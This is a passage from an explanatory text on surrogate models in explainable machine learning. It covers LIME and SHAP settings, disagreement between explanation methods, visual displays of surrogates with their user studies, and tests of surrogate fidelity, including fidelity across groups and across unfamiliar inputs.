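Changing the neighbourhood width can change LIME's explanation of a prediction. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a random forest's classification of a wine using several widths. At LIME's default of 0.75, several variables had non-zero weights. At 0.1, every weight was zero, and at 100, the variables' order of importance changed.

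The zeros follow from how LIME handles tables of numbers. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default method, which cuts each variable into quartiles and gives the surrogate only a one or a zero for whether a variant is in the same quartile as the original. When the width is tiny, the only variants with any real weight share every quartile with the original. Their inputs to the surrogate are identical, so it has no differences to fit. For linear targets, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true slopes, but also that a bad choice of width can make an important variable disappear from the explanation.

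When Poyiadzi and colleagues explained a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points, the weight of one variable even went from positive to negative as the neighbourhood shrank. On similar data, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) found that LIME drew nearly parallel boundaries for three inputs, although the target model's boundary ran in a different direction near each of them. LIME had picked up the overall shape of that boundary instead of its local shape.

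Several remedies make the sampling more local. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws all its points from inside a ball around the input. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which compares an input with similar cases rather than with the whole population. But someone still has to choose how big the ball is or how similar the cases must be. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates over a range of radii and showing how the weights change, which seems more honest. In the cubic example, a reader would see the slope grow with h and learn that small changes in x have little effect while large ones have a big effect.

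### Different weights on every run

Because LIME draws its variants at random, two runs on the same input can give different weights. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures this by repeating the explanation and averaging the cosine similarity between the resulting lists of weights, where 1 means every run gave the same relative weights.

How much the explanations differ between runs depends on the task. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applied LIME to models of energy systems. The explanations were very consistent for fault detection. For a neural network that predicted energy use, they varied more for cases near the boundary between building types, where a straight line fits poorly.

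Drawing more samples makes the explanation more stable. Garreau and von Luxburg's bound on the sampling error for linear targets shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that the weights also converge to fixed values for other targets. According to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a variant called S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs. Poyiadzi and colleagues instead show the variation by fitting 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh draw of 200 points, and plotting the average weights with their spread.

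Stability is a minimum requirement and doesn't guarantee accuracy. With unlimited samples and h = 2, the cubic example gives a slope of 2.4 on every run, although the true slope at that point is 0.

### Inputs that could not exist

Both methods query the target on inputs that nobody has observed. LIME's usual sampling ignores how variables are related, and so does the common version of SHAP, which mixes one person's values with other people's. For example, the bank's model from the first section approved anyone whose income was above a threshold, and in the bank's records exactly those people had savings accounts. Suppose that half the applicants were above the threshold, and consider one who was approved.

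If the absent variables take values from random applicants, SHAP tests combinations such as a high income with no account. Income gets 0.5 and the account gets 0, which correctly describes this model. SHAP can instead average only over real applicants who share the known values. Knowing whether an applicant has an account is then as informative as knowing their income, so each variable gets 0.25, even though the model never uses the account.

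Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call these the interventional and conditional versions, and note that the two give the same values only when the variables are independent. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) develops more accurate estimates of the conditional version. The savings account would remain in the explanation even with a more accurate estimate, because its exact conditional value is 0.25.

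The interventional version is better for finding out which variables a model uses, but it can test the model on combinations of values that are absent from the data. The bank's rule is so simple that it gives a sensible answer for a high earner with no account. A neural network trained on the same records, which include no such person, could output almost anything. The explanation would then depend partly on behaviour that never occurs in practice.

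### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared less about the exact numbers than about which variables ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one pushed the output up or down.

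The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP (the regression version of SHAP) and four methods based on the target's slopes. They trained a neural network on COMPAS data with seven input variables. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90.

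When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners and researchers conflicting explanations, participants in 86% of the responses either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

Han and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that eight popular methods, including all six in that comparison, fit a linear model around the input and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. Two methods can therefore disagree even when each gives the best fit by its own standard. Han and colleagues recommend choosing the neighbourhood first, then a method that would recover the target exactly if the target were linear. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, which would let readers see when two explanations differ only in their settings, though not which one is right.

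Explanation methods can also agree and still be wrong, because they can share a fault. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, built a target function that outputs x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or less, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. All the variables are independent and uniformly distributed from −1 to 1. When x₆ is negative, x₃ has no effect on the output, yet its exact Shapley value is 0.25x₃. This happens because the Shapley value averages over every order in which the variables can be added. In half of those orders x₃ is added before x₆, so the calculation still includes cases where x₆ is positive.

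That credit is defensible in explaining how this output differs from the average, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a list of what the target used here. In Amoukou and Brunel's experiments, the two variables in use made up only 41% of SHAP's top two and 53% of LIME's. Exact SHAP values would rank these variables correctly well over half the time, so the estimation or the scoring probably added further errors.

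Their remedy, R-LOCO, measures how much worse each case's prediction gets without each variable. It then groups cases with similar results and gives every case its group's average result. R-LOCO scored 97% on the same test.

### Grouping local surrogates into an overview

A local surrogate explains only one case, but a lender may have a million cases. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing a few explanations, chosen one at a time so that each adds as many new important words as possible. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, instead keep all the explanations and cluster cases by their SHAP values rather than their input values. Two applicants aged 25 and 60 then fall in the same cluster if debt drove both refusals, while two nearly identical applicants on either side of a threshold can fall in different clusters.

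*StrategyAtlas* (Collaris and van Wijk, 2022) turns this idea into an interactive tool for finding a model's "strategies", the distinct ways in which it treats groups of cases. The tool computes the contribution of every variable for every case, then places cases with similar contributions close together on a flat map. A cluster suggests a strategy. The user can examine it by colouring the map by one variable's contribution, comparing the distributions of values inside and outside the cluster, or reading a small decision tree that separates its members from all other cases. *RATE-Analytics* (Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk, 2024) reports that data scientists at the Dutch insurer Achmea used the tool on a model for accepting insurance applications and improved the production model as a result.

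*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar tool that runs inside a programming notebook and also combines clustering with a map. The machine learning researchers who helped to design it wanted to debug models, select variables and detect bias. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the same explanations can be clustered in many ways, so they leave part of the judgement to the user.

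Grouping loses information. A flat map can't preserve all the distances between cases with dozens of variables, so some cases that appear close together are not alike. A variable's contribution also doesn't show why it counted for or against a case. Income might count equally against two applicants, one because it is too low and the other because it is implausibly high for the job they stated. The map can put both applicants in the same place, and a reader would have to check their actual incomes to see the difference.

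Amoukou and Brunel give an example in which R-LOCO merges two strategies. The target function equals x₂ when x₁ is zero or more and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, so raising x₂ has opposite effects on the two sides. R-LOCO's standard measure squares the change in the output, which discards its direction, so the two sides look identical and the clustering can't separate them. Adding a signed measure fixes this example.

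Clustering doesn't fix poor explanations either. On a real diabetes data set, Amoukou and Brunel replaced each case's SHAP values with its cluster's average. The averages were no better than the individual values at identifying the variables the model's predictions depended on.

StrategyAtlas ends by describing clusters with a surrogate decision tree, which adds another approximation. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues object that this brings back the readability problems of trees. The tree describes cluster membership, the clusters summarise positions on a map, and the map summarises local surrogates. Even a tree that identifies a cluster's members perfectly does not show how well the local surrogates matched the target.

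## How proxy models are drawn and what readers learn from them

The four-leaf lending tree fits in a small table, and almost any drawing of it would be readable. The six-level tree that Di Castro and Bertini fitted to a neural network for credit risk has 101 nodes, and at that size the display largely determines which patterns a reader finds. Researchers have designed displays for every kind of fitted surrogate. They have mostly tested whether people can read the displays, which is easier to test than whether people form true beliefs about the target.

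### Trees with flow widths

Di Castro and Bertini draw a surrogate tree as pie charts joined by lines. The size of each pie shows how many cases reach that node, and its slices show how those cases divide between the classes. The width of each line is proportional to the number of cases that follow it. In the lending tree, 350 low-income applicants go to the "refuse" leaf and 100 to the "approve" leaf beside it, so the line to "refuse" would be 3.5 times as wide.

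Wide lines draw attention to the paths that most cases take, but a leaf with only five of 1,000 applicants almost disappears, even if it is the one where the target model's decisions are illegal.

Pointing at a node shows its rule, the number of cases and the fidelity there. Clicking on the node folds away everything below it, and the tool recalculates the overall fidelity. Folding the low-income half of the lending tree into a single "refuse" leaf would lose the 70 correct approvals and gain 30 correct refusals, so fidelity would drop from 88% to 84%. The user can also set a level of fidelity with a slider, and the tool cuts the whole tree to match.

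The six-level credit tree has less than a third as many nodes as the tree with 100% fidelity. But its 94% fidelity on 1,000 applicants means that it disagrees with the target on 60 of them, and the slider doesn't show whether those 60 are scattered or all belong to one group. The user has to check the fidelity of individual nodes to find out.

A tree also spreads each input variable over many branches. To show each variable in one place, Di Castro and Bertini add a table with a row for each leaf and a column for each variable, in which a bar marks the range of values that the leaf allows. Two scores appear above each column. Importance is the total reduction in impurity from splits on that variable, and rule presence is the share of splits that use it. In the lending tree, debt accounts for two of the three splits, so its rule presence is 67% and that of income is 33%. If each split is weighted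 by the number of applicants it divides, their importance is almost equal, at 51% and 49%. A reader who looks at only one score could conclude either that debt matters twice as much as income or that the two matter about equally.

Five people with machine learning experience tried the tool. They correctly answered practice questions about a small tree that classifies irises, then explored the credit model. Two of them spent almost an hour on it. Di Castro and Bertini report that these two drew many conclusions about how the variables relate to the classification, but the study had no comparison group and the conclusions were not checked against the network.

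### A grid for rule lists

A rule list is hard to read as text because the rules use different variables in different orders. RuleMatrix, a tool by Ming and colleagues, puts each rule in a row and each variable in a column. If a rule has a condition on age, the cell in that rule's row and the age column contains a small histogram of ages, with a grey box over the range the rule accepts. A reader can find every rule that uses age by looking down one column.

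The tool also shows how many cases remain for each rule, since a rule applies only to cases that all the earlier rules missed. A vertical stream to the left of the grid represents the cases still unclassified. At each rule, a branch leaves the stream and the stream narrows. The branch's width shows how many cases the rule covers. However, the small histograms show the whole data set unless the user changes a setting, so the age histogram at the seventh rule may consist mostly of people whom earlier rules have already classified.

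RuleMatrix shows two kinds of error separately, to the right of the grid. A number in a coloured ring gives each rule's fidelity, and striped boxes show how often the target model was wrong about the cases the rule covers. The ring is green for any fidelity above 80%, so a rule that disagrees with the target model's prediction in nearly one case in five has the same colour as a rule that always agrees.

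Users can filter the rules by how many cases they cover or how decisively they separate the classes. The tool collapses the rows of filtered-out rules instead of deleting them, so readers can see that something is missing. Users can also filter the data. Ming and colleagues did this with a neural network that predicted diabetes with 79% accuracy on its training data. They used the extracted rules to identify patients who seemed easy to classify, such as those with very high blood glucose. After they filtered those out, 62 patients were left. The network classified only 56% of them correctly, and many of them had diabetes that it had missed.

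They then added 31 training examples drawn from this group and retrained the network. Average accuracy on the test set rose from 72.4% to 75.5%. This is weak evidence that the extra examples helped, because the gain amounts to about six of the 192 test patients. The evidence that the network does poorly on this group is more convincing, because the 56% accuracy comes from comparing the network's own answers with the patients' real condition. That figure would hold even if the surrogate that led to the group were a poor one.

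In the usability study, nine people aged 22 to 30 had a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes to explore RuleMatrix. They then used it to answer questions about a list of 20 rules, such as which rule described the target most reliably or what the target would predict for a given patient. They got 120 of 126 answers right and took just under 15 minutes on average. Some mistakes came from the multiple-choice text rather than the chart, because people confused "29 < x" with "x < 29". One person did not realise that all the conditions in a row must hold at once. Ming and colleagues note that the grid can display more than 100 rules and 30 variables, but say they had only established that it is readable with fewer than 60 rules and 20 variables.

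### A tree with a column for each variable

SuRE, a tool by Yuan and colleagues, combines the branching structure of a tree with the aligned columns of a grid. Each node represents a rule. Its row shows how many conditions the rule has, and its column shows which input variable the last condition uses. Within a column, nodes run from low values on the left to high values on the right. A reader follows the lines down from the top to see how each added condition changes the outcome.

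Each node is a small square that grows with the number of cases. Colours divide it by class, and shading marks the cases that the target got wrong. The full text of a rule appears only when the user points at its node. An action in one view changes the others. For example, when the user selects several rules and points at one, bars in a side panel show how many of its cases the other rules also cover, which is useful because SuRE's rules can overlap.

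Yuan and colleagues first tested whether 24 students with machine learning experience could read the tree. The students either interpreted a marked node or searched for one that matched a description. On each of the ten scored questions, at least 22 students answered correctly.

The second study was closer to real use. Seven practitioners at a bank explored a model of loan defaults to write a summary of its behaviour, thinking aloud as they worked. Each session lasted 90 to 120 minutes. The researchers recorded 63 questions the participants tried to answer and sorted 53 of them into seven types. The most common types were looking for rules with some property (11 questions), working out how a variable affects the outcome (11) and working out what leads to a given outcome (10). Only three questions were about what causes the target model's errors.

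The participants mostly reasoned about single variables and almost never about more than two conditions at a time, although the display included longer rules. Adding a third or fourth condition to a surrogate's rules may raise its fidelity, but readers who ignore the extra conditions learn a shorter rule, with lower fidelity than the tool reports.

Several participants wanted to change a threshold and see what would happen, which SuRE did not allow. Those who knew lending mostly used the tool to test hunches, while the others browsed. All of them kept switching between the tree and two plainer text views, although the researchers had expected each person to settle on a favourite.

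### Stacked bars and movable thresholds

DeforestVis, a tool by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, shows how decision stumps, which are trees that ask only one question, vote on a class. Each rule therefore has only one condition. The tool draws a horizontal bar for each variable and splits it at every threshold the stumps use. Each segment's height above a zero line shows the combined vote for the likelier class, and its depth below the line shows the vote for the other class. The stumps that contribute to a bar appear beneath it, and pointing at a segment highlights the ones that contribute to that segment.

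The user chooses among 50 surrogates of increasing size before seeing any bars. A chart plots each surrogate's fidelity against its place in the sequence and shows how much fidelity it would lose if its thresholds were rounded to fewer decimal places. On breast cancer data, rounding to two decimals did not reduce fidelity.

The choice of surrogate can change the explanation as well as its precision. In one example using diabetes data, the surrogate with the highest fidelity had six stumps for insulin. Three voted for diabetes and three against, and the one with the most voting power was split almost evenly on one side of its threshold. In the eight-stump surrogate, which matched the target somewhat less often, insulin counted only towards diabetes. A reader who chose the simpler surrogate would get a clear account of insulin that the higher-fidelity one does not support.

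DeforestVis also lets users move thresholds, an option SuRE's users had wanted. In the breast cancer example, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues raised a threshold for cell shape from 0.15 to 0.25 because most of the cases between 0.20 and 0.25 were benign. Such an edit may make the surrogate more accurate, but it does not change the target, so the surrogate may describe the target less faithfully. The researchers accept this because they also intend the surrogate as a possible replacement for the target.

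They evaluated the tool by interviewing five machine learning specialists for about 90 minutes each, with no set task. All five were positive, though two said the tool took effort to learn. One pointed out that the table of test cases compared the surrogate's predictions with the true answers, and suggested showing the target's predictions instead. Without them, readers cannot tell from the table whether the target makes the same errors as the surrogate. Another specialist thought that doctors and other domain experts would find it easier to adjust whole variables than individual stumps, but no domain experts took part.

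### Curves and their vertical axis

The curves of an additive surrogate seem the easiest display to read. If the target model predicts a quantity such as bicycle rentals, the vertical axis has the same unit as the prediction.

For a classifier, the curve's height is usually in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, which raises a 50% chance of approval to 67% but a 5% chance to only 9.5%. The same step on the curve therefore changes the probability by different amounts for different applicants, and the curve's shape doesn't show this. Charts for different variables may also use different vertical scales, which can make a minor variable look as important as a major one.

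A curve also looks equally definite along its whole length, even where there is little data. If only three applicants in the data are over 85, the right-hand end of the age curve depends on those three unless the builder generated synthetic applicants. Some tools draw a histogram under the curve to show how much data there is in each range.

### Flat maps of many dimensions

When the target has more than a few input variables, another option is a flat map of cases like the one in StrategyAtlas. The map inevitably distorts some distances between cases. Four points can all be the same distance apart in three dimensions, but at most three can be on a flat map. With ten variables, eleven cases can be equally different from one another, and the map has to place some of them closer together than others.

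Some maps also show the target's decision boundary. The software lays a fine grid over the map, works back from each grid point to a full set of input values, runs the target on them and colours the point by the output. Working back involves guesswork, since many inputs could belong at the same point. The grid also misses most possible inputs. A grid of 100 by 100 points tests 10,000 inputs, whereas ten variables with only three levels each have 59,049 combinations. Two separate areas of the same colour may therefore be parts of a single region that the flattening split, and a smooth border may hide exceptions that no grid point tested.

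Chatzimparmpas and colleagues use a more modest map that plots only real training cases and places them according to which side of each stump's threshold they fall on. Cases that fall on the same side of every threshold end up close together, even if their original values are quite different. When the user moves a threshold, lines show where the affected cases go. One of the five specialists thought that clusters would become hard to make out as the number of stumps grew. Plotting too many cases also crowds the map, and Chatzimparmpas and colleagues cite a recommendation from Collaris and van Wijk to show at most 5,000.

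### Whether a visible model helps people

The usability studies show that people can learn these displays in minutes. Controlled experiments have tested whether seeing how a model works helps people predict what it will do and notice when it is wrong.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some saw the weight of each variable, and others saw only the prediction. For nearly all the apartments, every version of the model predicted the same price after rounding, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

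The model was simple enough to show directly, without a surrogate, so participants saw exactly how it worked. There is little reason to expect better results from surrogates, because they only approximate the models they explain.

To test whether people catch errors, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high.

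| Participants | Set-up | Result for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | New York prices | People who saw the weights corrected the price less |
| 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | People who saw the weights corrected the price less |
| 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 800 | Two-variable model only; half were warned of the unusual layout | People who saw the weights corrected it less, but only without the warning |

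In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing its predictions. They followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-variable model as a black box. Everyone would have estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately by following the model. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at both guessing the model's predictions and estimating prices.

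Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload made people who were busy with the weights overlook the odd layout. Another possible reason was that participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. People who could see the weights guessed well, and accurately guessing a prediction that was too high may have raised their own estimate. Two results support the overload explanation. The difference remained when the fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and a one-line warning removed it.

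The participants were members of the public doing a single task, so the result may not carry over to doctors or loan officers. But it shows that an accurate and very simple display can make people worse at catching errors. The researchers suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, and having people make their own estimate first.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal measured how well people could predict a classifier's output before and after seeing explanations of its behaviour, for both text and tables of data. Few of the five methods they tested clearly improved people's predictions. LIME helped with tables but not clearly with text. A method that compares each input with typical examples helped people predict how the output would change when the input did. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped them,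 so asking users whether they like a display is a poor way to evaluate it.

### Experts who trust the picture

*Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, tested how critically data scientists read such displays. Each of the eleven participants was given a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six worked with the curves of an additive model and five with SHAP charts of a different model. The researchers had set up six common problems for them to find. For one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. This put a sharp spike at 38 in the chart for age.

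Only four of the eleven questioned the spike. One participant who saw it dismissed it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." One person noticed that three job categories were the same one under different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because they were public and widely used.

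The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the variable names rearranged so that the least important variables appeared most important. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to mention suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and no less willing to put the model into use. Across groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for use.

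Only 1.9% of participants could accurately explain the score on the vertical axis of the single-variable charts, and 48% misunderstood it altogether. Many thought it was the model's prediction or the true answer. Even so, people who used the additive curves answered factual questions about the charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and found the work less tiring. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were false. However, neither kind of display stopped people from approving a model they had reason to doubt.

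Experience helped somewhat. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution* and found a similar contrast. Novices let curiosity guide how they used the tools, while experts worked efficiently and cautiously. Novices may therefore be more likely both to explore a display and to believe what they find in it.

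### Faults that surrogates have exposed

Surrogates have a better record when people use them to look for faults. Even in the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design an apartment that would fool their model because they could see how much it added to the price for each bathroom. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Unlike their participants, who had a price to estimate, they knew what they were looking for and had time to look.

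*AI/ML for Network Security: The Emperor has no Clothes* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that fits a small decision tree to a network-traffic classifier and produces an accompanying report. The researchers applied it to published classifiers that they could reproduce. The trees exposed shortcuts, like the skin-cancer model's reliance on an unrelated mark. They also pointed to spurious correlations and to classifiers that would fail on traffic unlike their training data. If every recorded attack came from the same computer, for example, a classifier could score almost perfectly by recognising that computer. The variable that identifies the computer would probably appear in the surrogate tree's first split.

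This kind of shortcut is the easiest fault for a small tree to show, because it affects most cases and takes few conditions to describe. An engineer can also easily check for it by intervening on that one variable, so a wrong tree wastes only about an afternoon.

Using the same tree as a reason to trust the classifier is much riskier. A tree with 95% fidelity can look sensible while the classifier does something else in the other 5% of cases, and a reader who sees nothing suspicious has no particular test to run. The risk is greater because people tend to accept what a chart shows and find reasons for it, as seen in the user studies. A surrogate is therefore more useful for identifying possible problems to check than for showing that the classifier has none.

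Comparing additive surrogates can also expose faults in a black-box model. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana, Hooker and Lou (2018) examined risk-scoring models that outsiders were not allowed to query. They fitted one additive model to the recorded scores and another to actual outcomes, such as whether a person reoffended or repaid a loan. Both additive models use the same input variables, so a reader can overlay the two curves for each variable. If the score curve rises steeply for people under 25 while the outcome curve stays flat, the score overstates the risk associated with being young.

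The second curve gives the reader a benchmark for the first, which an ordinary surrogate lacks, but the benchmark is only as reliable as the records behind it. Records of who was arrested again don't show exactly who committed another crime. If the police watch some groups more closely, both curves may rise together, which would hide the problem.

The comparison also requires data that include the variables the score depends on. If an important one is missing, the surrogate attributes its effect to variables that correlate with it. The researchers proposed a statistical test for such gaps and found that the data ProPublica used to analyze COMPAS probably lacked at least one key variable that COMPAS uses. Like the nonlinearity Rudin pointed out, this gap could make a surrogate fitted to those data depend on race even if the score does not.

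## Testing whether a fitted proxy is faithful

A close match between a surrogate's outputs and the original model's does not show that the surrogate is faithful. A surrogate fitted to COMPAS, for example, could match most of its scores and still be wrong about whether COMPAS uses race. The table lists four kinds of stricter test, from the least demanding to the most.

| Test | What has to match | What the tester needs |
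|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers on a typical set of inputs | The target's recorded answers |
| Rare classes and unusual inputs | Answers within each class, group or region, and on inputs unlike the training data | Enough rare and unusual cases |
| Interventions | The change in the answer when someone changes an input | Permission to query the target |
| Internal causes | The effect of changing a value in the middle of the computation | The target's weights |

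Comparing the proxy's outputs with the black-box model's is the easiest test to pass, and a common one according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations.

### The 90% trap

Suppose a lender's model approves 90% of applicants. A surrogate that approves everyone matches the model's decisions 90% of the time, so it has higher fidelity than the four-leaf lending tree, which scores 88%. Yet this surrogate uses no information about the applicants and cannot explain any refusal.

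The score is high only because approvals are common. Fidelity calculated separately for each class is 100% for approvals and 0% for refusals, and people who were refused are the most likely to want an explanation. *Unifying VXAI* cites earlier work that reports fidelity per class for this reason. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, who used an overall score in DeforestVis, acknowledge that such scores may be inadequate when classes are unequal in size or when some errors are more serious than others.

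Another remedy is to compare the surrogate with a trivial alternative. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines the skill of a surrogate g as

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

Here f is the target, r is a reference model that the tester chooses, and D is the average squared difference between two models' outputs. If the outputs are coded as 1 and 0, D is the share of cases on which the two models disagree. A surrogate that matches the target perfectly has a skill of 1, and one that matches it only as well as the reference does has a skill of 0.

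With "approve everyone" as the reference, the surrogate that approves everyone has a skill of 1 − 0.10/0.10 = 0, and one with 94% fidelity has a skill of 1 − 0.06/0.10 = 0.4. The network behind the lending tree approved 48% of applicants, so the obvious reference is "refuse everyone", which disagrees with the network 48% of the time. The tree's skill is 1 − 0.12/0.48 = 0.75, so it captures more of its target's behaviour than the surrogate with 94% fidelity does.

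A skill score is still an average. On 1,000 applicants, the surrogate with 94% fidelity gives a different decision from the target for 60. If the target refused all 60, the surrogate reproduces only 40 of the target's 100 refusals.

### High fidelity without the network's advantage

When the target predicts a quantity, such as a price, the usual fidelity score is R², the share of the variation in the target's output that the surrogate accounts for. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses R² to measure how closely the best linear surrogate g can imitate a network f, and calls the result the linearity score:

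λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. This is Burger's formula with the target's average output as the reference.

Eshbaugh trained three models on each data set: a neural network, a linear model fitted to the true values, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions. The last three columns show how well each model predicted the true values, also measured by R².

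| Data | Linearity score | Linear model | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve, x · sin(x) plus noise | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The artificial curve was a check on the method. Its left and right halves mirror each other, so the best straight line through it is flat and the correct score is near zero.

In the insurance example, the network was worth using only because it beat the plain linear model, 0.87 to 0.78. A linear surrogate cannot reproduce that advantage, however high its fidelity. The linearity score of 0.92 suggests that the surrogate captures nearly all of the network's behaviour, but someone who studied it would learn about the part that a simpler model could have supplied anyway.

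More oddly, the surrogate predicted costs worse than the plain linear model. Two least-squares fits to the same records can differ this much only if the network's errors vary linearly with the inputs, for example if it underestimates costs more for older people. Better training might have removed such a pattern. Eshbaugh reports no spread over repeated runs for these figures either, so the 0.67 may reflect this particular network more than surrogates in general.

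### Groups, regions and unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate can match the target well on average but poorly for some of the people it covers. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity separately by sex or race on four data sets covering income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They tested four explanation methods, both local and global. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Giving poorly matched groups more weight when fitting the surrogate narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not close them.

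A surrogate can be equally faithful for two groups and still misstate the gap between them, because its errors can favor one group and hurt the other. Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. A surrogate refuses 100 of the approved men, approves 100 of the refused women and copies every other decision. Its fidelity is 90% for both groups, yet it approves 500 people in each, so the lender appears to treat them equally. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate misstates the gap between two groups by exactly the difference in its average error, counting wrong approvals as positive and wrong refusals as negative. Here the average error is −0.10 for men and +0.10 for women, and the difference of 0.20 equals the whole gap in the lender's approval rates. Someone defending an unfair model can also deliberately make its surrogate look harmless, a practice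 called fairwashing.

A local surrogate's errors can be largest near the input it is meant to explain. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 inputs where the network was almost undecided. For each input, he fitted a surrogate to 3,000 random variants and tested it on 4,500 others. Average skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the chosen input. The overall figure was high because 78% of the test variants lay far away, where the surrogate did better, and only 4% lay close by. At the chosen inputs, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Inputs so near the boundary are probably hard cases, but they are also where an applicant might reasonably ask what tipped the decision.

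Random variants can distort a fidelity score in another way. When Burger added bell-curve noise to five numerical variables in US census records, about 73% of the resulting records had an impossible value, usually a negative capital gain or loss. If both values are zero in the original record, the noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of variants. Preserving the correlations between the variables didn't help. A fidelity score averaged over these variants would mostly measure fidelity on people who cannot exist. The problem depends on the variables. With a different set, which left out capital gains and losses, LIME's own sampler produced impossible values only 0.2% of the time.

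Inputs unlike the training data are a harder test. For California house prices, Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of the income distribution and then tested it at both extremes. In the lowest 10%, the linearity score fell from about 0.65 to 0.29. In the highest 10%, the score stayed at about 0.65 even though the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93, so the surrogate's fidelity did not reveal that the network had become unreliable there. The surrogate's own error rose from about 0.72 to 0.84, which made it more accurate than the network in the highest 10%, after being much less accurate in the middle.

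Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, had already found similar gaps in small transformers. Their proxies were copies of a network with one part of its attention simplified, so they are closer to replacement models than to surrogates. How much attention draws from an earlier token depends on how well the current token's query vector matches the earlier token's key vector. Researchers often compress these vectors to a few dimensions so they can plot and interpret them. Friedman and colleagues ran the network with the compressed vectors to see whether its behavior changed.

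The networks had learned to close brackets of 20 types in the right order, with nesting up to ten levels deep. A proxy with just four dimensions matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the proxy's predictions differed considerably from it. When the nesting was deeper than in training, the original closed about 75% of the brackets correctly. A proxy with eight dimensions did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

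A different simplification, which made attention draw only on the single best-matching token, closed deeply nested brackets slightly better than the original network. People relying on this proxy would therefore overestimate how well the network copes with new inputs, whereas those relying on the previous one would underestimate it.

The first failure probably happened because compression keeps whatever varies most in the data. Here it kept coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which were enough for familiar patterns. It removed the finer distinctions that the network also needed for new patterns.

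For networks trained to complete Java code, agreement between proxy and original was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but no lower on Java code with deeper nesting. The gap between Java and the other languages was widest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For that task, simplifying a single attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in a layer) reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. Friedman and colleagues tested only small models and simplified one part at a time. They note that simplifying several parts at once might have larger effects.

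### Comparing responses to changes

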